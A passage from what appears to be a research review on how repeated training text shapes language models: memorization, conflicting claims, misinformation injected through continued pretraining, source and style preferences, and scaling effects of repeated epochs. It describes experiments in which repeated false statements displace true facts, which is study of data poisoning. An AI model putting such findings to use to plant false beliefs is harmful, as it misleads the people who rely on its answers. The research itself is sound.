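| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in different orders | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% accuracy overstates what the model learned from one text. The model got a third of the birth dates right because the date always came directly after the name, but it did poorly on the other details. Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%.

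To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person. In effect, it had learned that someone with this birth date, university and major works at Meta, so a question that gives only the name supplies none of those cues. When the model had trained on five shuffled and reworded versions, the classifier was right almost every time from the start of the biography, so the name alone was enough.

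Identical copies can be more useful than this experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the first training stage, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one fixed biography. Varied biographies of other people also helped. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples probably need to resemble the fixed ones.

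Real corpora contain many questions and many differently worded biographies, so a model can still learn to use a fact that occurs in only one wording. Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into ordinary pretraining and found only a modest difference between identical copies and reworded versions.

### Paraphrased claims and machine-written text

When 1,000 sites each reword the same press release, the differences in wording get the claim past deduplication and also make it easier for a model to use the claim in answers. An extraction test might still find nothing, because the model may be unable to recite any of the versions.

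Rewording also adds weight to well-established facts, where the extra weight is warranted. People state these facts in many different ways, which is one reason models can answer questions about them. Semantic deduplication would therefore remove some of the variety that helps models use facts, along with the undue weight of a reworded press release.

Developers can also create the variety themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using small language models to rewrite rare but important texts before training, and point out that these models don't need to know the facts. But a model that doesn't know the facts can't correct errors in the source, so they would recur in every version.

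If a developer had each of 100,000 pages rewritten into 100 versions, the effective sample size of the 10 million documents would be roughly equivalent to 909,000 independent ones at ρ = 0.1, but only about 123,000 at ρ = 0.8. The more capable model would get little new information from most of the rewrites, while a mistake on one page would still occur 100 times in different words.

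## When texts disagree, does the more repeated claim win?

If a model only reproduced frequencies, it would give each of two conflicting claims a probability equal to that claim's share of the texts that take a side. In the dam example, the earthquake claim would get 0.9. Experiments suggest that this baseline predicts models' behavior fairly well when each side always gives the same answer. It predicts less well when one side's answers vary, when one claim appeared much later in training, or when the texts differ in style or source.

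The baseline's prediction also depends on how researchers score the test. If they only record which claim gets the higher probability, a claim made in 51 of 100 texts should win every time, just like one made in 90. So a claim that wins 72% of comparisons does not necessarily have a probability of 0.72.

Repeating text in the training data changes the model's parameters and can affect every later answer, whereas repeating it in a prompt affects only the response to that prompt.

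### One right and one wrong solution for every problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on corpora that each had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one.

In one corpus, the errors were random, so a wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another corpus, the wrong solutions followed the same false rule for every problem of a given type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

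Researchers often test such models by checking whether the right answer gets a higher probability than one wrong answer. This overstates the preference for truth when the errors are random. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, the average in this experiment. A model might learn that half of all solutions are wrong without learning which error goes with which problem. It would then give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer about 0.04. The right answer would be 12 times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though the model gave right and wrong answers the same total probability.

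Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(right answer) / [P(right answer) + total P of all possible wrong answers]

Each problem appeared in the corpus with one right and one wrong solution, so a model that only reproduced these frequencies would score exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the error could take.

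| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the right answer | Random errors: share of the right answer | Consistent false rule: share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer had a modest advantage over random errors, 9 points above neutral. In the pair test, it was 37 points above chance. The right answer had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any model size. The shares slightly below 50% arose mostly because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. When the solutions were equally long, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

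Small models give some probability to answers they have never seen, so the smaller models' low shares don't show that they favoured random errors. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions. The smallest assigned just 64.1% of the probability to the right answer, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

Random and consistent errors also had different effects on the answers the models wrote. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. This is weaker evidence of a preference than the share, because dividing the errors among many alternatives can be enough to make the right answer the most likely one.

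### Why random errors lose

Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours whichever set of answers a model can store more compactly. In one experiment meant to support this, the wrong solutions followed false rules, chosen at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's success rate in pair tests from 47% to 79%. But the right answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the wrong answers' probability between two rules. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for right answers grows with the complexity of the false rules.

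Predictability seems to matter more. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against the consistent rule. In a third corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem helped determine which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could partly learn. The right answer's share fell to 43.1% to 44.7% in that corpus.

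That last result could mean that the models gave more weight to the false pattern or that they were less sure of the right answer. Between the right answer and the wrong answer that the pattern picked out, the right one still had about two thirds of the probability. One consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication and left the other steps correct, was an exception. The right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no established explanation for this.

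A consistent falsehood did as well as the truth in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names throughout half of the training text, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The models were then tested on pairs of true and altered versions of new paragraphs, and they gave the true version the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

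### Two or four wrong answers for each right one

Krestnikov also varied the number of wrong solutions. The next table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters when the errors were random, with two training runs per row. The last column, calculated from the two measured shares, shows how many wrong solutions would have the same weight as one right solution.

| Wrong solutions per right one | Share if only frequency mattered | Measured share | Measured share, equal lengths only | Weight of one right solution |
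|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 1.8 to 2.3 |

For example, with four wrong solutions, the odds of the right answer were 36.1 to 63.9, or 0.56. Frequency alone would give odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so the right solution had about 2.3 times the weight of a wrong one.

The count matters, because the right answer's share fell from 56% to 36% as wrong solutions were added. But that share stayed above the frequency baseline throughout. Krestnikov concludes that the preference for the right answer does not shrink as errors become more common, but does not claim that it grows.

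A correct answer with 36% of the probability can still be the most likely one. If four wrong answers split the other 64% evenly, each would have 16%, so a user who always took the most likely answer would get the correct one.

Wrong solutions that follow a consistent false rule agree with each other. Krestnikov tested this case with 3.5-million-parameter models, on a corpus where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution. The pair test is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

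| Right and wrong solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model favoured the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% and 60% | 72.2% |
| 30% and 70% | 85.3% |
| 20% and 80% | 90.4% |

A model that matched frequencies perfectly would favour the wrong answer in every pair once wrong solutions were in the majority. In practice, the probabilities varied from problem to problem, so the preference for wrong answers rose more gradually. The model still clearly shifted towards wrong answers as they became more common, even though the alternatives were correct.

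These results suggest that copied errors are particularly dangerous, because copying turns an isolated mistake into the kind of consistent error that these models did not filter out. If 90 websites reprint an article with the wrong date, they all give the same wrong date, whereas 90 people who misremember the date independently will probably give many different ones, none of which gains much weight.

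### Recent repetition against older knowledge

Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when this text contradicts facts the model learned earlier. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts. For each fact they chose one plausible false answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. The training texts repeated either the true or the false answer in the style of news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and academic writing.

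| Share of texts with the false answer | Model's answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Many of the remaining answers were neither the true answer nor the chosen false one. At an even split, these made up roughly 25% to 35% of answers, so the true answer was slightly to moderately ahead. The paper's abstract reports over 55% false answers for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90%.

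The original pretraining data almost certainly contained the true answers many times. Over all of training, true statements probably far outnumbered false ones, even in the run with only false texts. The models still favored the false answer, so total counts can't explain the result. Recent texts had more influence, as one would expect if the effect of earlier exposures fades.

However, the new corpus contained only texts about the 52 facts, whereas a real update would dilute each false claim with much other material. The training also damaged the models more generally. Their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and after longer training on false texts they often produced fragments or repetitive loops when asked to justify a false answer. Churina and colleagues therefore show that repetition can displace a known fact, but not how much repetition this would take in an ordinary update.

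They also found that models often switched suddenly to the false answer after a long period without visible change. This might partly reflect the scoring. If the true answer's lead shrinks steadily, a test that records only which answer is ahead shows no change until the lead disappears.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models with up to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 false statements per fact, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. With 500, the results were mixed, and the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

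In the smallest model, even those 15 wins were narrow. Repetition had cut the true capital's lead from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token. It went from being about 100 million times as likely as the false one, per token, to 1.2 times as likely.

### Winning one test and losing another

A claim can win when researchers ask the model about it directly but have little effect when the model has to use the fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a simple program tries to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program uses only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.

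After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests. But its answers led the program to choose the false capital in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% after training on true statements. Across the eight models, training on false statements raised this rate by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The game was designed to tolerate a single wrong answer, which hides part of the effect, but the gap already appeared in individual questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answer matched the false capital in 42.4% of games, compared with 100% in the direct tests. Repeating a sentence had taught the model to complete similar sentences more reliably than to reason from the claim.

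When Tian and Rizoiu tested a real piece of misinformation, some parts of the claim lasted longer than others. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages containing the false claim.

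The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The models often left out the number 183 but kept the story about arrests. In a further test, models learned the story from the misleading wording even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24.

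Training was brief and the researchers tested the model soon afterwards, so 1.76% is not an estimate of the share needed in pretraining. The results also varied a lot across the three runs, in which 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers mentioned arrests. But the experiment shows that a claim can spread into answers on a broader subject even when it makes up far less than half of the training text.

### Style and spelling at equal counts

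Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, varied the writing style of conflicting claims while keeping the number of texts equal. They invented two contradictory biographies for each of 1,000 people and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, on five texts of each biography. All five texts of one biography used the same style, and all five of the other used a different one. The researchers then tested which biography's details the model assigned a higher probability in short, plain statements.

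| First style against second style | Details from the first style favoured |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

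The model favoured the more formal text even when the test statements were in the style of a novel, so similar wording in the test and training text doesn't fully explain the result. Models from three other families, two of them tested in Chinese, showed the same preferences to varying degrees. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

These effects are fairly small, since the less formal version still won about four times out of ten. For a very rough comparison, Krestnikov's smallest models favoured the more common answer in 72% of pairs when it had only a 60% majority. The models and tasks are too different to work out how many extra copies would have the same effect as a formal style, and no one has measured this directly.

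### Learning which source to follow

Formal writing might have an advantage because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. Li and colleagues tested this idea with biographies that began with the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers belonged to two groups that contradicted each other. For some people, the training data also included biographies without a named source, most of which agreed with one group. For the others, it included only one biography from each group.

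The model learned to favour the group that the majority had supported, and applied this preference to the people for whom the counts were equal. The preference was stronger when the majority was larger, and almost absent when the extra biographies were evenly divided. The model could even learn to favour issues of one newspaper with a volume number below 1,000 over later issues, or the reverse.

The same method changed the preference for formal writing. The model favoured novels after fine-tuning on data in which nine texts supported the novel-style version for every one that supported the newspaper version. This supports the idea that models learn which kinds of text to weight more heavily, but all the evidence comes from fine-tuning on invented biographies. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the original preference arose this way in pretraining.

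In an earlier experiment, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (*Taken out of context*, 2023) found a similar effect in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also included unattributed descriptions that matched those from one of the outlets. They then tested which outlet's description the model gave for the other 20.

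| Share of the extra descriptions that matched TechNews | Model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the last row, neither outlet was more reliable, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. In the other rows, the model nearly always gave the description from the outlet that had been right more often, although both outlets had described each of the 20 chatbots. Berglund and colleagues tested only whether the model could recall the description. Early attempts to test whether it would also act on the description were inconclusive.

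Both experiments show that repetition can work indirectly. A source gains weight when other texts agree with it, and that extra weight carries over to claims that nobody else has repeated. This could be useful if the agreement comes from independent reports. But if 89 websites reprint an agency's story without naming the agency, a model might treat the reprints as 89 texts that confirm the agency's reliability. Neither experiment tested whether copies have this effect, but nothing in the training loss would prevent it.

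### Repetition inside a prompt

People often give a model several documents and ask it to answer from them. If the documents disagree, the model has to resolve the conflict without further training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place, product or event, and the model had to choose between the two answers.

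The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second table. Most models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and both above individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

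The researchers then gave the social media side an apparent advantage in three ways. The table shows how much each one changed the models' average preference.

| What supports the social media claim | What supports the rival claim | Average shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | One government table | 33.9 points | All models favour social media |
| One table that names both users | One government table | 6.2 points | Models still favour the government |
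| Two identical tables from the same user | One government table | 30.0 points | All models favour social media |

The second row has two sources supporting the claim but no repeated table, and the third has a repeated table but only one source. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a second source. Repeated tables without a named source also mostly beat a single table with a named source.

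Telling models to consider the credibility of sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but often failed to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as it originally gave without one. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for government sources. In such simple cases, software could also delete the duplicate table before it reaches the model.

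Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single answer letter and did not let the models reason step by step. Models that first compare their sources in writing might do better or worse. We also can't infer from these results how much weight a repeated claim gains in training, because a model can use both copies at once in a prompt, while in training they may be billions of tokens apart.

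Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. This sometimes happens even when people know the correct answer or the statement comes from a less credible source. Language models show a similar pattern, but that doesn't mean they share a mechanism with people.

### What is still unknown about large models

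Mathematics is unusual because a model can work out the right answer from the problem, which may be why the right answer had an advantage over random errors. A model can't work out why a dam failed from the question alone. In the earlier example with 90 reprints and ten separate articles, both sides also give a consistent answer, so Krestnikov's results give no reason to expect the model to favour the true cause just because it is true. The agency story would probably win because it has more copies, unless the model had learned to give more weight to the kind of source that published the other ten articles, or had trained on those articles much later.

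Nobody has tested this prediction in the pretraining of a large model on ordinary web text. Krestnikov's largest models had about 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics. The other training experiments trained finished models on a small amount of new text, usually about invented people or a few selected facts. Souly and colleagues did plant documents during full pretraining runs, but no ordinary text contradicted the behaviour the models learned from them.

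A direct test would insert pairs of contradictory claims into a large web corpus and vary the number of copies on each side. Some claims would need to appear as identical copies and others as independent articles, with the same mix of sources and timing. Without such a test, it is uncertain how many reprints would outweigh one well-sourced report, or whether that number rises or falls as models get larger.

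## How does repeated text affect what the model learns from everything else?

Repeated text can make a model worse at predicting text that isn't repeated. If the model uses some of its parameters to memorize a passage, it may have fewer left for the rest of the corpus. Researchers test for this by measuring the loss on documents that aren't in the training data.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of these tokens appeared once, and the other 10% were repeats of a small random sample. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times, which raised its loss on new text to about that of a model half its size. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have done much less harm.

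The damage was small when the sample repeated only a few times or very many times. It was greatest around the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning the model had nearly memorized that text.

### Damage to copying

The repeated text did the most harm to the models' ability to copy from a prompt. Hernandez and colleagues tested this ability with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, pasted eleven times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the worst repeat count, general loss rose by no more than it would have if the model were 1.15 times smaller. On the copying test, some models performed as if they were three times smaller.

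Models do much of this copying with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Dursley" has already appeared on a page, an induction head helps the model complete "Durs" with "ley". In one such case, a small model trained on unique text gave "ley" a probability of 92%, compared with 10% for a model trained with repeats. The second model did slightly better on some other names, so this example alone doesn't prove much. But when repeats made up 3% of the training text, a general score for how well induction heads find matching tokens fell more than overall performance did.

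Training on repeated text made the models better at reciting that text and worse at copying new text from a prompt. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorization displaced the copying mechanism, but when they looked inside a small model, they found no clear evidence of how this happened.

Some of the harm lasted longer than the model's memory of the repeated text. The researchers took a model pretrained on 90% repeated tokens and fine-tuned it on program code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse on code than a model trained on code from scratch.

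### The most damaging repeat count

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* repeats the experiment but gives larger models more text, about 20 training tokens per parameter in the main runs. Its models had 34 to 344 million parameters and trained on educational web pages. Repeats always made up 10% of the training tokens, and only the number of copies of each repeated document varied.

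The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, including 690 million tokens of repeated text. The next table shows how much distinct text these repeats can contain.

| Times the model sees each repeated document | Distinct tokens in the repeated part |
|---|---|
| 2 | 345 million |
| 10 | 69 million |
| 155 | 4.5 million |
| 1,000 | 690,000 |
| 10,000 | 69,000 |

The loss on new text was highest at about 155 repeats, and generally lower with either fewer repeats of more text or more repeats of less text. Across all the models, the worst repeat count raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%.

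These percentages look small, but reducing the loss even slightly takes a lot of extra compute. The researchers fitted a curve to the models trained without repeats:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 · C^(−0.317)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the largest model, C is about 1.42 × 10¹⁹, and the curve gives a loss of about 2.93. With two thirds of that compute, it gives about 3.01, roughly the model's loss at the worst repeat count. The repeats therefore raised the loss about as much as losing a third of the compute would have, though they made up only a tenth of the tokens. If the model had learned nothing from them, the effect would have been closer to losing a tenth of the compute.

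The smaller models lost the equivalent of 19% to 26% of their compute. All these figures are rough, because the curve has three constants fitted to only six runs, and the researchers trained each configuration once. They are more confident that the loss peaks at an intermediate repeat count.

The experiment is also harsher than training on a typical corpus, because every repeated document has the same number of copies. In C4, most groups of near-duplicate pages are pairs and a few are enormous. A real corpus with 10% repeats would probably hurt performance less than one in which every repeated document appears the most harmful number of times.

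### Why both extremes do less harm

Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak by comparing what a model gains and loses by memorizing. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose the larger model could memorize the repeated 10% of its training text perfectly, at the cost of performing like the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss would be

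0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour the trade even though it makes the model worse on new text. The reasoning resembles the knapsack account, in which a model stores whatever lowers its training loss most.

When a large amount of text repeats only twice, the model has too much to memorize and sees it too few times. When a tiny amount repeats thousands of times, the model memorizes it easily and has plenty of capacity left. Between these extremes, the model can memorize the text, but doing so takes up much of its capacity.

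The storage limits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured suggest that a shortage of space explains the 2022 experiment better than the 2026 one. After 100 exposures, their models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, memorizing 100 million tokens at a loss of 2.0 would take about 290 million bits, more than a third of the capacity of a model with 800 million parameters. The 4.5 million tokens in the later experiment would take only about 19 million bits, under 6% of its largest model's capacity. These estimates are crude because the storage limits were measured on invented biographies, but they suggest that a shortage of space may not be the whole explanation.

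*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* offers another explanation, based on linear regression. Suppose a program learns to predict a number from 100 features, but the number also depends on other features that the program isn't given. Across many different examples, the influences of these hidden features mostly cancel out. In repeated copies of one example, the hidden influence is the same every time, so it adds up, and the program wrongly treats it as an effect of the 100 features.

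If C_u and C_d are matrices that summarize the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, the extra error on new examples is proportional to

tr[(C_u + r·C_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²·C_d) (C_u + r·C_d)⁻¹]

where tr means the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The r² is what distinguishes copies from new examples. With r different examples in place of each set of copies, the hidden influences would partly cancel, and this term would have r in place of r².

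The table gives approximate values of this formula for 10,000 training examples, of which 1,000 are repeats. It gives the error as a percentage of the error that the hidden features cause even with perfect training.

| Copies of each repeated example | Distinct repeated examples | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repeats) | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9% |

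With 10 copies of each, the unique examples still outweigh any repeated one. With 1,000 copies, the single repeated example has enormous weight, but it can distort only one combination of the 100 features. Ten examples with 100 copies each have enough weight to distort the result, and they can do so in ten ways. Language models are far more complicated, so the calculation shows only that a peak can arise without anything peculiar to language models.

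### Why the trend can't continue to very large models

In the 2026 experiment, larger models were most vulnerable at lower repeat counts. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 repeats and the largest at about 155. The researchers summarized the trend as

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives about 8 repeats. For one with 70 billion, it gives 0.9, which makes no sense, because a model can't see a repeated document less than once.

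The formula breaks down because the repeats always make up a tenth of the training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, ten times as many parameters means ten times as many tokens of repeats. But the amount of distinct text at the worst point grows by a factor of about 70, so it eventually exceeds the space set aside for repeats. (The paper attributes the problem to this amount growing faster than compute. Its own fit has it growing slightly more slowly than compute, though much faster than the number of training tokens.)

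Hernandez and colleagues similarly extrapolated from their results that seeing data just twice would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this extrapolation assumed only 100 billion training tokens, far fewer than such models normally get.

### A few passes over the whole corpus

Repeating an entire corpus a few times does little harm. Muennighoff and Rush (2025) trained 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to study what happens when developers run out of new text. For a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training only on unique text. Beyond that, the benefit of more training eventually fell to zero. In these runs, a large amount of text repeats only a few times, which is the safer end of the range in the earlier experiments.

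They describe the declining value of repeated text with a formula for how much new text it is worth:

effective tokens = U · [1 + R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R\* is a constant that sets how quickly further epochs lose value. If R\* were 15, four epochs would be worth about 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 epochs would be worth about 10.5, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 16.

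In this formula, more epochs never make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they eventually do. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared the loss with what the same number of new tokens should have achieved. The simplest version of their formula treats repeated tokens as new ones but adds a penalty to the loss:

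penalty = P · R · N/U

Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, while doubling the amount of unique text halves it. In a more detailed version, which fits better, each additional epoch does more harm than the last.

The researchers then used each of three formulas to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, and trained the three resulting models.

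| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and Rush | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The best result came from a larger model that saw the text fewer times. The harm also depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. When Lovelace and colleagues increased it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P fell by about 70%, although the models did worse when they saw the text only once. The internal repetition study used a weight decay of 0.01, so the damage it measured might have been smaller with a more common setting.

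### How often can developers repeat a good source?

Developers usually repeat selected sources rather than the whole corpus. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text mixed with one specialized source at a time. They included each source one to seven times and tested the models on new text of the same kind.

| Source | Best number of passes |
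|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medical text | 3–4 |

Sources on which the models reached a lower loss could be repeated more often. In the researchers' theory, such text contains less random detail, so the model can learn real patterns for longer before it starts fitting noise. Varying the amount of unique text from 2.5% to 10% of the training tokens barely changed the best number of passes.

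These numbers are best for the source itself but may not be best for the model as a whole, because every additional pass replaced some web text. They may also be too high for many real training runs, because Li and colleagues kept the step size constant in their main experiments. When they reduced it during training, as developers commonly do, the loss began to rise after fewer passes.

They also tested whether repetition harmed performance on other kinds of text. They kept mathematics at a fixed share of the training tokens, but replaced some of the new mathematics with mathematics that the model saw two or four times. The loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed. This is good evidence that a few passes over a large source don't cause the kind of damage that Hernandez and colleagues found at around 100 repeats. As a replacement for new text, mathematics seen four times was nearly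 as good as new mathematics, but Wikipedia became clearly worse after two passes.

The best number of passes rose slightly with model size in these experiments, but Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found cases in which it fell. They always used 100 million tokens of specialized text, which supplied 80% of the training tokens. On a collection of mathematical texts, 16 passes worked better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but 8 worked better for a model with 520 million. The larger model's result held in all twelve paired comparisons, and 8 passes required half as much training as 16.

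The studies' designs help explain why their results differ in direction. Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more unique text, so the ratio N/U in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty stayed the same. Wang and Kanamori kept the amount of text fixed, so the ratio grew about fifteenfold between their smallest and largest models. However, Lovelace and colleagues' formula also predicts that more unique text should allow more passes, which Li and colleagues did not find at a given model size.

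A developer with a fixed amount of specialized text shouldn't simply reuse the number of passes that worked best for a small model. When a 520-million-parameter model used the number that was best for an 80-million-parameter model, its loss was 0.85 higher on medical text and 2.49 higher on legal text than with the best number tested. Wang and Kanamori had more success using the full loss curves of three small models to choose three candidate pass counts for each source. For both sources, the candidates included the best of the seven pass counts they tested on the large model.

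### Why small trial runs choose the wrong mixture

Developers often choose how much of each source to use by doing short training runs on small amounts of text and applying the results to the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail badly when a good source is scarce, because the short runs repeat that source less than the full run does.

One experiment mixed web text with WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles. The best mixture was the one that gave the model the lowest loss on new WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, that mixture was 15% WikiText, so the model saw those articles almost five times.

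In a trial run with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was instead 100% WikiText, because even with that mixture the model saw each article only about twice. In the full run, the same mixture would repeat every article 32 times.

The researchers corrected this by shrinking the source along with the run. If T is the number of tokens in the full run, h is the source's share of them and n is its size, the model sees the source T·h/n times. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this number unchanged:

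(T/16 · h) / (n/16) = T·h/n

The trial then used only about 7 million tokens of WikiText, but it repeated them as often as the full run would at any given share. Its best mixture was within 10 percentage points of the right one. The table also shows the trend the researchers fitted to several trials of increasing length.

| Number of trials | Tokens used, as a share of the full run | Error without matched repetition | Error with matched repetition |
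|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 85 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 44% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 4 | 94% | 1 point | 11 points |

Matching the repetition is therefore most useful when a developer can run only one short trial. With two or more, the ordinary method did about as well or better for this model, because the change in the best mixture between trials showed the trend.

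The correction also failed for the smallest model (30 million parameters). In the full run, that model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, and the shrunken source had too little distinct text for the model to learn from. Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on the scarce sources, so their best mixtures might not be best for other purposes.

Unplanned duplicates cause the same problem, because a short run may include only one copy of most documents, as in the FineWeb team's simulation.

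### When repetition beats new examples

Repeating a few examples works much better than using many different ones when pretrained models are fine-tuned on worked solutions with long reasoning before the answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found this in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They gave each model the same number of updates and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

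| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 25.7% |
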